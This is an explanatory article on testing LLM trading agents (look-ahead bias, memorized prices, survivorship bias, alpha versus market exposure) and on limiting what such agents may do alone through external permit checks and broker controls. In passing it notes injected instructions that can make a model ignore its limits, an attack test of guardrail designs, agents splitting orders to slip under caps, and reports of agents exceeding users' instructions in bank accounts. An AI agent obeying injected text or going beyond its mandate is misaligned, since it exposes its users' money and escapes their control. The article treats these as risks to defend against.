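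*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), a preprint from November 2026, is the most detailed attempt to separate these causes. "Beta" is the usual name for exposure to the market. The paper introduces a backtest called rta-bench-1, which covers three periods of the US stock market: the rise of 2026, the slow fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. An agent starts each period with $100,000 and picks from 56 large companies. It can hold at most ten stocks and can't borrow. Every fifth trading day, its program sends the model prices, indicators, the current holdings and up to three recent headlines per stock. The model replies with orders, and the simulation fills them at the next morning's opening price and deducts trading costs.

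Wang ran six models a total of 91 times. In named runs, the models saw real companies and dates. In blind runs, they saw codes such as S01, numbered days, prices rescaled to start at 100, and headlines with the names masked.

### News that arrives too early

Look-ahead bias is an error that lets an agent use information from after its decision. It often occurs because the backtest matches headlines to prices by calendar date. If a company publishes its results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes, such a backtest pairs the headline with the 16:00 closing price, so the agent can trade at that price using news that had not yet been published.

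Wang measured the effect with a trading rule that uses no language model. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports results above expectations or a better outlook, and bets against it after bad results or a worse outlook. When Wang matched 2026 headlines by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), or $3.20 on $1,000. When Wang instead released each headline at its minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade, or 67 cents. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines earned 103.0 basis points each in the first version and lost 8.3 in the second, because prices had already moved by morning.

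Leaked information does not always help an agent. When Wang gave two models the evening's headlines before they decided, their returns did not measurably improve, partly because their orders still filled at the next day's prices. But a tester can't know in advance which leaks will affect the results, so the test has to exclude them all.

One way to check whether a test leaks future information is to replace all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and run the test again. If anything the agent received up to that day changes, future information has leaked. Wang tried this on 48 planted leaks, including headlines with timestamps four hours early. The check missed 12 of them when the days were chosen at fixed points, because the agent often made no decision on those days. It caught all 48 when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made a decision.

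*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps future information out of its backtest of S&P 500 stocks by marking each record with the time it became available and giving the agent only records available before its decision. A company filing counts as available once the regulator accepts it, and a news article 30 minutes after publication.

### A model that knows how the period ended

Correct timestamps don't remove what a model learned in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For moves after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different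 from zero. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

This kind of memory can influence a trade without anyone noticing. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the model Step-3.5-Flash only prices and trading volumes for Chinese stocks. When it saw the real ticker symbols, it justified buying the distiller Kweichow Moutai by calling it a "liquor leader" and a chip maker by citing a price jump on 18 October. Neither fact was in the data. When codes replaced the tickers, its explanations contained only figures like recent returns and volatility. After the researchers also removed the prices, the model still traded when it had the tickers but stayed entirely in cash when it had only codes.

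A tester can avoid the problem by using only dates after the model's training cutoff, but that often leaves just a few months of data, and the period restarts with each new model. Hiding company names lets testers use older data, but only if the model can't work out what was hidden. Zhu and colleagues had ten models try to identify companies and dates from masked data. The best model included the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and none got both the company and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases. Headlines contain more clues than prices, so masking may work less well on news. Masked tests can also miss preferences the agent may have about particular companies, which could affect its choices when an investor uses it with names visible.

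Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, offer a statistical test. For each company and date, they estimate the probability that the model has absorbed information about the outcome. This score, which they call lookahead propensity, is clearly positive for the training period and drops to almost zero after it. They then examine whether the model's forecasts are better where the score is higher. In simplified form, the regression is

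outcome = a + b × forecast + c × score + d × (forecast × score)

A positive d suggests contamination. If b is 0.2 and d is 0.5, a forecast has a weight of 0.2 where the model remembers nothing and 0.5 where the memory score is 0.6, so more than half of its apparent value at that score depends on memory. Gao and colleagues found this pattern when models used headlines to predict stock returns and earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending. In both cases, the pattern was no longer statistically significant after the training cutoff.

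Wang's results are less clear-cut. GPT-5.6 Luna recalled 2022 well, but its forecasts were no better with real names than without. In 43 pairs of runs, showing the names raised the return by an average of 1.3 points and also raised market exposure. The two studies used different tasks, so memory may help with only some kinds of question. A tester therefore has to measure the effect of memory on the specific agent being tested.

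### A list of companies that did well

Wang's stock list shows how strong survivorship bias can be. Its 56 companies are among the largest today. Holding equal amounts of each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 index fund. Nobody could have drawn up that list in January 2020, because it required knowing which companies would stay large. An agent that picked from it at random would have seemed to beat the market by about 23 percentage points on average.

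Earlier tests often used even fewer stocks. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that FinMem's developers tested it on five stocks over six months, and TradingAgents' developers used three stocks over three months. Popular choices included Tesla and Amazon, which were already well known as winners. Tests can avoid this bias by using the list of companies as it stood on each date, including those that later went bankrupt or left the market.

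Li and colleagues also show how fragile such results are. FinMem's developers had reported a return of 61.8% on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li and colleagues ran FinMem over the same months, it returned 19.9% with GPT-4o mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. Both results beat holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%. On Microsoft, however, FinMem returned −7.1% with GPT-4o mini and 12.8% with GPT-4o, while holding the stock earned 21.2%.

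### Splitting a 12% return

Suppose an agent returns 12% in a year in which cash earned 3%, the stock market 10% and growth stocks 14%. To find out how much of this came from choosing good stocks, an analyst can extend the earlier calculation of alpha (α) with terms for cash and growth stocks:

R − C = β(M − C) + s(G − M) + α

R is the agent's return, C is the return on cash, M is the market's return, and G is the return on growth stocks. β measures the agent's exposure to the market, and s measures its lean toward growth stocks. The analyst estimates β and s from daily returns by finding the values that make the formula best fit the agent's gains and losses.

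Suppose the estimates are β = 0.9 and s = 0.5:

| Part of the return | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | | 3.0 |
| Market | 0.9 × (10 − 3) | 6.3 |
| Growth style | 0.5 × (14 − 10) | 2.0 |
| Alpha | 12 − 3.0 − 6.3 − 2.0 | 0.7 |

The agent returned 12%, two points more than the market, but an investor could have earned most of that difference without it. A mix of 40% in a market fund, 50% in a growth fund and 10% in cash has the same exposures as the agent's portfolio and would have returned 11.3%. Only the remaining 0.7 points could be due to skill.

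Then come the running costs. Suppose the model costs $20 a month, or $240 a year:

| Account | Fee as a share of the account | Return after the fee | Alpha after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 0.4% | 11.6% | +0.3 points |
| $20,000 | 1.2% | 10.8% | −0.5 points |
| $3,000 | 8.0% | 4.0% | −7.3 points |

With the same trades, the agent is slightly worthwhile for the largest account, but the owner of the smallest would have done much better in an ordinary index fund. The agent's fee on the couple's $20,000 is also higher than the $200 a human manager would charge at 1%.

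Trading costs depend mainly on how often the agent trades. In a test by Cai and colleagues, five agents could rebalance every day for 44 trading days. They bought and sold between 22 and 44 times the value of the account, which cost them roughly 1 to 2.5 points of return. At that pace, a full year of trading would cost 6 to 14 points. These estimates include the gap between buying and selling prices, but not the effect of large orders on the price. The couple's single monthly order costs far less. If buying a fund costs 0.05%, they pay 27 cents on their $530 deposit.

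### How much is luck

An alpha of 0.7 points is, on its own, almost no evidence of skill. In Wang's data, the standard error of a run's alpha, which measures how far luck typically moves the estimate, was about 7.2 points a year, so an alpha would have needed to be around 14 points to be distinguishable from chance.

The model's own randomness adds to the uncertainty. Pairs of Wang's runs with the same model and market but different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. The seed determined which company got which code. But runs with the same seed still differed by 5.4 points when Wang repeated them on a slightly different version of the program, so the company codes were probably not the main cause. A single run can't reliably rank two models, and a customer who connects two agents to a broker and keeps the winner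 learns very little about which is better.

Testing many agents makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of agents that have no skill. If a developer tests 20 independent versions, all without skill, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Someone who sees only a version that passed can't tell that the developer tested 19 others.

### What the 91 runs showed

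The agents' average returns in blind runs look respectable in some markets and poor in others:

| | 2026, rising | 2022, falling | 2020, crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Six models, lowest to highest average | −0.6% to +8.1% | −8.4% to +1.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Average share of money in stocks | 57% | 44% | 49% |

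The last row explains much of the table. The agents kept around half their money in cash, so they lost less than the index fund when the market fell and earned less when it rose. They also changed their holdings at bad times. At the market's peak in February 2020, they had 69% of their money in stocks. At its low in March they had 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the rebound, only 42%. (The couple's agent can't do this, because it needs both partners' approval before any sale.)

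None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average was −2.3 points a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to +0.1, so the agents' stock picking added little or nothing on average and may have reduced returns. In the median run, market and style exposure made up 78% of the return over cash, using the absolute value of each part. The same calculation gives 92% for the 12% example, or 8.3 of 9.0 points.

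Agents can also be tested on their individual trades, which are much more numerous than runs. Wang compared each of 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random company from the same sector on the same day. An agent without skill would average the 50th percentile, and these agents averaged the 54th. The stocks they sold beat the index fund by 0.32% over the next five days.

The trend-following rule, which buys stocks whose short-term average price rises above their long-term average, did better than every model's average in 2026 and 2020. But its 67.4% result isn't a reason to use it, because the rule picked from the same list of stocks that turned out to be winners, and holding on to rising stocks works especially well on such a list.

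All five models that traded more than a few times preferred companies with good news, but the news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with the following week's returns. Wang then ran two of the models without any headlines, and again with headlines about the wrong companies. Without headlines, the return was 0.3 points lower on average, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7. With the wrong headlines, it was 2.2 points lower, again with an interval that included zero. The agents therefore showed no measurable loss without the correct headlines, although the test could have missed a benefit of two or three points from having them. Agents without headlines did lose somewhat more in their worst week.

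Speed may be part of the explanation. Prices reacted to earnings news within about an hour, and Wang found no reliable profit in trading after that. An agent that reads public headlines at the end of the day gets news that prices already reflect, at least for the largest US companies.

### Following a rule

The agents were much better at following rules. In one experiment, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the program labelled the market uncertain or in retreat. Its share in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 points, and its largest drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. The rule did not measurably improve its returns or its choice of stocks.

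Cai and colleagues similarly found that models obeyed numerical limits. All 90 portfolios proposed by five models complied with a limit of 10% per company and 20 companies in total. The models were not shown a further set of limits, based on how easily each stock trades, so software had to enforce them, and it cut a holding in 37 cases.

These results support using an agent the way the couple do, to carry out a plan rather than to find bargains. They don't prove that an agent will obey every month. Wang measured the average share in stocks, not how often the agent broke the rule, and the test of the cash rule on its own covered only one model. Cai and colleagues' 90 proposals all concerned a single trading date.

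### How far the result reaches

Wang's study is a single-author preprint, and Wang also wrote the software and runs the ranking. The six models are mostly small or mid-size, and none is among the three that Roberts saw in Robinhood's app. Each model answered once per decision, without tools to look anything up. The three Claude models were run with only one seed per market. A larger model with better tools might find something that these missed.

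Zhu and colleagues tested that possibility in another market. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, traded 300 large Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026. Names and dates were hidden, and the agents could call six research tools as often as they liked. Five of the ten beat the index, which gained 36.9%. The researchers then split each model's average return into a common market part, nine styles and stock selection:

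| Model | Total | Selection | Style | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

Stock selection hurt nine of the ten models and added almost nothing for the tenth. Every agent gained from its investment styles, mainly by holding volatile stocks that had recently moved. The four agents with the worst selection also traded the most, so trading costs may account for part of their shortfall. Some conventional statistical models trained on earlier prices trailed the index, but one returned 86.6% with a drawdown, or fall from its peak, of 7.4%. The highest-earning agent returned 85.3% in its median run, with a drawdown of 24.5%.

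Li and colleagues instead extended the test period. Their framework, FINSABER, covers two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that later disappeared. In these tests, the advantages reported in earlier studies shrank sharply. The agents were too cautious in rising markets and lost heavily in falling ones. Wang's agents, by contrast, lost less than the market in 2022, perhaps because they could spread their money or stay in cash, while those in FINSABER mostly timed trades in individual stocks. The models' training data probably covered many of the years in FINSABER. If that had any effect, it should have improved the agents' results, so it is unlikely to explain why they did poorly.

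### Studies that do find skill

Some recent studies report returns well above the market. In the daily test by Cai and colleagues, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 returned 13.7% after trading costs and one using DeepSeek-V3.2 returned 9.7%, while an S&P 500 fund returned 5.8%. The test began after every model's stated training cutoff, so the returns are unlikely to come from memorized market data. But the test lasted only 44 trading days, each result came from a single run, and the researchers had adjusted their prompts on overlapping data. They describe the returns as "not validated alpha". The ranking of the five models also changed with the trading schedule, as GPT-5 came first when agents bought once and held but last when they traded daily.

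Another part of the study gives stronger evidence of skill. Several agents first scored the stocks, and a final model then chose how much of each to buy. Using the same saved scores, the study compared this model with an equal split among the top-rated stocks. Four of five models beat the equal split, by up to 5.3 points, when the scores came from GPT-5, but none did when they came from DeepSeek-V3.2. The final model may therefore improve on an equal split when the analysis it receives is good. However, all the portfolios began on the same day and ran for the same two months, so a few stocks that happened to rise could have produced the whole difference.

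*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) also tried to rule out memory. Four agents scored S&P 500 companies with names hidden, and two other programs used the scores to build a portfolio of 20 stocks. Between January and August 2025, the portfolio returned 32.2%, compared with 8.5% for an index fund. All 20 runs had a higher Sharpe ratio than the fund, with an average of 1.40 compared with the fund's 0.64. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the small relation between scores and later returns vanished, which suggests that the scores contained some real information.

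All twenty runs covered the same 145 trading days, though, so they are not twenty independent tests. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T, where T is the number of years. For 145 trading days it is about 1.3, much larger than the 0.76 gap between the portfolio and the fund. A version without the language models' scores still reached 1.14, so most of the result came from the other programs. The portfolio's volatility was also high, at 42% compared with 23% for the fund, and its average drawdown of 31.7% was more than twice the couple's limit. When Jeon and Lee extended the test to 2024 and 2025, the portfolio's advantage shrank in steadily rising markets.

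The study by Caner and colleagues, whose agents screened stocks for an optimiser, avoids two common errors. It used a model whose training data ended before the test began, and it included companies that later left the index. But its reported Sharpe ratio of 1.09 may owe much to choosing the best combination of risk estimate and portfolio goal after seeing the results. The study names five ways of estimating risk and three goals, which makes 15 combinations. If these were 15 independent strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best would still show about 1.1 over the two-and-a-half-year test by luck alone. The combinations had a lot in common, so the real inflation is smaller, but 1.09 is still not a fair estimate.

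Caner and colleagues also report a Sharpe ratio of 8.16 for November 2023 to April 2024, when the S&P 500's was 2.09. Those six months fall inside the longer test period, so the result isn't independent confirmation. A convincing follow-up would be to fix one combination now and run it on data from after the study.

### Live contests

A live contest removes two of these problems, because no model can have read about prices that don't exist yet. LiveTradeBench streamed current prices and news to trading agents for 50 days. AI-Trader ran agents on US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies. According to Jeon and Lee, models that excelled on conventional benchmarks did worse in LiveTradeBench, and agents without risk management performed poorly in AI-Trader.

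The drawback, as Wang points out, is that each day happens only once. Nobody can repeat the contest to see how much of the result was luck, and a model released next year can't trade the same days. An agent can also win a short contest by luck. Suppose agents without skill have returns that typically differ from the index by 10 percentage points a year. Over 50 trading days, the typical difference is 10 × √(50/252), or 4.5 points, and about one agent in six will beat the index by more than that. With ten such agents trading independently, the chance that at least one beats it by more than 4.5 points is around 82%.

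A live trial is more useful for finding practical faults. It can show whether orders reach the broker, whether the agent handles a missing price, and whether its reports match the account.

### A test in nine steps

Every test should compare the agent's portfolio with an index fund, or a mix of index funds, that has about the same risk. For the couple, that means 35% in a broad share fund and 65% in a bond fund.

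| Step | What to do | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the plan | Write down the model version, instructions, dates, number of runs and index funds before the first run | Nothing changes after the first result | Any change: start again with unused dates |
| 2. Check the rules | Run 60 simulated months, including a crash, a missing price and an unclear instruction | Every order fits the mandate, and the agent asks when it should | One breach: correct it and repeat all 60 |
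| 3. Look for leaks | Randomise all data after a decision day and replay | Everything the agent received up to that day is identical | Any difference |
| 4. Look for memory | Test after the training cutoff; on older dates, compare blind and named runs | The result holds after the cutoff | The agent does well only on older dates or with real names |
| 5. Check the stock list | Use the list as it stood on each date | It includes companies that later failed | It contains only today's companies |
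| 6. Repeat | Make at least five runs each in a rising, a falling and a crashing market, and keep them all | The average lead over the index funds is larger than the usual gap between runs | The lead is smaller, or depends on one run or market |
| 7. Measure skill | Split the returns into exposure and alpha | Alpha is positive and at least twice its standard error | Anything less: treat the return as exposure |
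| 8. Subtract costs | Deduct trading costs, model fees and data subscriptions for the real account size | The agent is still ahead of the index funds | It is behind |
| 9. Try it live | Use a small sum for three months | Every order and report is correct | Any order that nobody can explain |

Step 2 requires 60 months because a short record without mistakes is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that makes a mistake in 5% of months has a 54% chance of getting through 12 months without one, but less than a 5% chance of getting through 60.

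An agent that chooses its own investments has to pass all nine steps. Few private investors can run steps 3 to 7 themselves, but they can ask the provider for the results and treat a missing result as a failure. None of the studies above reports an agent that would pass step 7 in several different markets. An investor whose agent fails step 7 can buy the index funds instead.

The couple don't ask their agent to beat the market, so they need only steps 1, 2, 8 and 9, with a different condition for costs. Their agent should match the two index funds, and its fee should be small compared with the plan's expected return. With 35% in shares, a 4% equity premium and bonds at 2.5%, that return is 3.9% a year. A fee of $20 a month would take 1.2 percentage points of it, almost a third, and the couple would be better off with an automatic monthly purchase of the same two funds. At $1 a month, the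 agent would cost them 0.06 points.

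## Setting what the agent may do without asking

An agent that passes every test can still place a wrong order later, so its user has to decide in advance which actions need a person's consent. The couple's mandate lets the agent invest the monthly deposit without asking but requires both partners' approval for any sale. The mandate is only text, which the model can misread, so the couple also need limits that hold even when it does.

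### Four levels of authority

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four levels of increasing authority, in which an agent informs, recommends, acts after approval or acts alone. For example, an agent might report how far shares have drifted from their target, recommend a new mix, carry out a rebalancing that a person has approved, or rebalance without asking. The same model can do all four, so the level depends on its permissions.

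An agent can have different levels of autonomy for different actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven properties of a task that matter when delegating it. For a trade, the most useful are how much damage a failure would do, whether the trade can be undone, and how easy the result is to check. The damage depends mainly on the size of the order.

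Tomašev and colleagues give a financial trade as an example of an irreversible act. Nobody can cancel a completed trade, but reversing its effect may be cheap. If the agent puts $530 into the share fund by mistake, the couple can sell the next day. At 0.05% per trade, buying and selling cost about 53 cents. With a volatility of 16% a year, the fund typically moves by about 1% a day, so they might also gain or lose around $5. Money transferred to a stranger's bank account, by contrast, may be impossible to recover.

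Some decisions are also easier to check than others. The couple can redo the sum behind the monthly deposit in a minute, but they can't verify on the day of purchase that a particular company is a good investment. The agent should therefore have less freedom to buy shares in a single company, even in a small order, than to make the deposit.

| Action | Money at stake | Can the couple undo it? | Can they check it? | Level |
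|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report balances and prices | None | Nothing to undo | Yes, in the broker's app | Inform |
| Suggest a new target for shares | None until they accept | Yes | Only partly, because it depends on forecasts | Recommend |
| Sell shares to return to the target | Possibly thousands of dollars | Yes, but they may owe tax | Yes, with arithmetic | Act after approval |
| Invest the monthly deposit | $530 | Yes, cheaply | Yes, with arithmetic | Act alone |
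| Move money out of the account | Up to the whole account | Perhaps not | Yes, but possibly too late | Never |

These levels shouldn't be permanent. Han argues that an institution should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the stored evidence changes materially. In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, but this crossed the lender's threshold, so the updated model no longer reproduced the earlier refusal. After a new model version, the couple could require the agent to get their approval for every order for three months before letting it act alone again.

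### The delegation envelope

A delegation envelope is the set of actions an agent may take alone. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define it as

D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

Here A is the set of all actions the agent could take, and ∧ means "and". An action a belongs to the envelope D only if it fits the task (σ), is based on permitted information (ε), follows the permitted method (π) and falls within the agent's authority (ι).

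The couple's $530 order meets these conditions if it invests this month's deposit, is based on current prices and balances, buys the fund further below its target, and falls under a mandate still in force. An order based on a month-old price would be outside the envelope even if it turned out to be a good investment.

The agent acts without asking when an action is within set limits, asks when it is close to them, and stops when it would exceed them. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a travel agent program may rebook a domestic flight without asking if the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It asks first if the increase is close to that cap, and may not change an international trip without approval.

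The formula only classifies actions as inside or outside the mandate, so a user still has to decide which actions are borderline. One way is to set two limits. The couple could let the agent make purchases that leave shares at 40% of the account or less, require approval between 40% and 43%, and have the software block anything higher.

A list of permitted assets is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a new tool can enlarge the set of actions an agent may take without asking. Armesto and Kolb show that stricter conditions can only shrink this set, but that holds only while the possible actions stay the same. Finder reports that Robinhood's outside agents can now trade cryptocurrencies as well as shares and options. A mandate that banned only options would have allowed the cryptocurrency orders.

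Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. For example, an institution may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same payment. In a portfolio, an agent with a limit of $1,200 per order could make a $2,000 purchase as two orders of $1,000. It could do this without intending to evade the limit, because a model may respond to a refusal by trying a smaller order. The agent therefore needs limits on totals as well as on single orders.

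### More confidence for graver actions

Some conditions are uncertain, such as whether an instruction means what the model takes it to mean. For these cases, Armesto and Kolb offer a second version:

D = { a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a)) }

R(a) measures how serious the action is, and α is the confidence the action requires, which never falls as R rises. The probability must be for all four conditions holding together. If the program assigns each condition a 97% probability and they are independent, the probability that all four hold is only 89%.

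Armesto and Kolb don't give values for α, but a user can estimate them from the cost of asking. Suppose an order is right with probability p, a wrong order would lose L dollars, and asking costs c dollars' worth of time. Acting alone then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. If people catch every wrong order they see, the agent should act alone only when

p ≥ 1 − c/L

If interrupting both partners costs $2, the agent needs to be 90% confident before placing an order that could lose $20 without asking. It needs 99% confidence if the order could lose $200, and 99.9% if it could lose $2,000. If the partners catch only half of the wrong orders, asking is worth half as much, and the threshold for a $200 loss falls to 98%.

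It is hard to estimate p. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, so the model's own estimate is a poor guide. A record of past orders is better, but the couple would need about 300 orders without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, which would take 25 years at twelve orders a year. Exact limits on size and assets suit them better because a program can check these without estimating a probability.

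The envelope is still a proposal. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a software company that develops related products, report no experiment testing whether it reduces unauthorised actions.

### Why the limits belong outside the model

A limit written in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it. Models usually follow simple numerical limits, and all 90 portfolios in the test by Cai and colleagues stayed within theirs. But an agent that breaks a limit in 1% of its orders has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in 60 monthly orders. A hidden instruction in a document could also cause the model to ignore the limit.

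The wording of a mandate can matter too. Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring how much of an envelope changes when someone paraphrases the instructions. If ordinary software enforces a $1,200 limit, rewording the prompt does not change that limit.

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose a design in which the model can only suggest an order. A separate program with fixed rules decides whether to allow it, and the connection to the broker accepts only orders with that program's permit. The couple's $530 order would go through five steps:

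1. The model fills in a form with the account, the mandate version, the fund and the amount. It can add its reasons, but these don't count toward permission.
2. The checking program confirms that it knows the agent and that the mandate and limits are current. It then compares the order with the limits and the account's latest balances. If it can't obtain a balance, it refuses the order.
3. If the order passes, the program issues a signed permit. The permit contains a hash, which is a short code computed from the exact order, as well as an expiry time and a number that works only once.
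4. The program connected to the broker checks the signature and the expiry time, then computes the hash again. If the fund or amount has changed since the check, the codes don't match and the order stops. Otherwise, the program sends the order and marks the number as used, so the same permit can't buy the fund twice.
5. The system records which rules the order passed or failed. It treats the purchase as complete only after the new holding appears in the account.

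An order that needs approval waits at the second step. The expiry time keeps a Friday approval from triggering a purchase the following Wednesday, after prices have changed.

Gong and colleagues compared this design with two weaker ones on 48 fixed test cases from corporate treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. The cases were 36 attacks, eight valid actions and four in which a service was paid for but never delivered.

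| Design | Attacks that got through, out of 36 | Valid actions accepted, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent connects directly | 36 | 8 |
| Checks inside the agent's own program | 20 | 8 |
| Separate checks and single-use permits | 0 | 8 |

The simple checks inside the agent's program stopped orders with excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates or missing approvals. They did not catch outdated rules, injected instructions, repeated orders, or changes made to the recipient or payment route after the check.

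The test is weak evidence of how often real agents fail, because it used no live language model. The researchers wrote the attacks and the designs, and they acknowledge that perfect scores are expected when a mechanism is mandatory or missing. They did not test stolen keys or an attack on the checking program. The separation also can't correct a bad rule. If the couple type $12,000 instead of $1,200, the software will enforce $12,000.

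Checks on an agent's orders protect the portfolio only if the agent cannot reach the broker without passing them. Robinhood, for example, lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. If the agent can call the second tool directly, separate software has to make sure the checks run first.

### Limits for the couple's account

The couple could use these limits:

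| What the software checks | Agent acts alone | Both partners decide | Software refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one order | Up to $1,200 | Above $1,200 | |
| Total trading in one day | Up to $3,000 | | Above $3,000 |
| Shares after a purchase | Up to 40% | 40% to 43% | Above 43% |
| Type of order | Purchases | Sales | |
| Assets | The two permitted funds | | Anything else, including leveraged funds |
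| Payment | Cash in the account | | Borrowed money |

An order must pass the check in every row of the table. The $1,200 limit covers two monthly deposits, so the agent can still invest both if an order fails one month. If the agent put $1,200 into shares instead of bonds and shares then fell by 35%, the mistake would cost $420, or about 2% of the account. The 43% ceiling comes from the couple's 15% loss limit, because with 43% of the account in shares, the same fall would cost them about 15%. The percentages for shares have to fall when the mandate's targets do, or the software will still allow 40% in shares in the final year.

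Suppose the couple add a $2,000 tax refund to their usual $530. The account would then hold $7,200 in shares, $13,330 in bonds and $2,530 in cash, or $23,060 in total. The table shows what would happen to three orders from this starting point.

| | $530 of the bond fund | $2,000 of the bond fund | $1,000 of a triple-leveraged share fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Passes | Needs approval | Passes |
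| Day's total | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Shares afterwards | 31% | 31% | 36% by value, 44% by exposure |
| Asset | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Result | Goes to the broker | Waits for both partners | Refused |

A limit on the value of shares isn't enough if the agent can buy leveraged funds. A triple-leveraged fund aims for three times the market's return each day, so $1,000 in it behaves roughly like $3,000 in ordinary shares. The account would appear close to its 35% target, but its exposure would exceed the 43% ceiling.

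The $2,000 order follows the mandate because bonds are further below their target, so asking takes a little of the couple's time without changing the result. The agent could also avoid asking by splitting the order in two, and the $3,000 daily limit wouldn't stop it. The couple can prevent this by adding a monthly limit of $1,200 on purchases without approval.

They still need the daily limit because software can trade quickly. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested its in-app agent before release, allows automations to run as often as every minute. At one $1,200 order a minute, an agent could trade the value of the couple's whole account in 20 minutes. The daily limit would stop it after two orders, because a third would bring the day's total to $3,600.

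The daily limit also slows deliberate changes. An investor with $60,000 in cash who wants 39% in shares has to buy $23,400 worth, which takes eight trading days at $3,000 a day. In the couple's account, which is about a third of the size, the same change would take three.

With a 4% equity premium, spreading the $23,400 over eight days costs the larger investor only about $13 in expected return, although prices could move much more than that in either direction. In exchange, an investor who notices on the first evening that the agent is buying the wrong fund has at most $3,000 of purchases to correct.

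### What brokers control

Few private investors can build a checking program, so they depend mainly on their broker's controls. Robinhood's main control, the ring-fenced account, limits only trading. An outside agent can still read the balances, holdings and transactions in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

The ring-fenced account is an individual account, so one partner would have to hold the couple's house money alone. The account itself would not require the other partner's consent to a sale.

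The overview mentions no maximum for a single order or a day's trading, so the money in the account is the main limit on the size of the agent's trades. Finder reports some other limits, such as a ban on transferring or lending cryptocurrencies. But restricting the agent to shares would not exclude leveraged funds that trade on an exchange like shares. The agent may also be able to borrow, since the employee agreement refers to agent accounts with margin (money borrowed from the broker). The couple should choose an account without margin.

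Robinhood's in-app agents ask for confirmation by default, but the overview warns that an outside agent can trade without it if the customer has told the agent not to ask. A confirmation step that depends on the customer's instructions to the agent has the same weakness as any other limit in a prompt. Customers can disconnect an agent at any time, but Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* also states that the company does not supervise or monitor outside agents.

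Several larger firms have restricted outside agents much more. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they were blocking agents that log in with a customer's password, according to The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Such an agent looks like the customer to the bank's systems and has all of the customer's permissions, so the bank can't let it read a balance while preventing it from making a payment.

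A separate connection for agents solves this problem. According to International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Schwab plans to offer MCP connections that let outside agents look up balances and do research but not move money.

| Firm | What it allows outside agents to do | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts and trade in one | Act alone |
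| Schwab | Look up balances and research, once its planned connections are ready | Recommend |
| JPMorgan Chase | Read some data through approved services | Recommend |
| Citigroup | Read limited data through approved services | Recommend |
| Wells Fargo | Use the customer's login at the customer's own risk, under terms effective 24 November 2026 | Act alone, unless the bank restricts access |

Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* quotes Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, defending the firm's blocking of AI agents: "We can't control it, the client can't control it." He said Schwab blocked major agents ten to twenty times a week, which is very few for a firm of its size. Axios also reported, according to International Business Times UK, that some agents appeared to exceed their users' instructions inside bank accounts.

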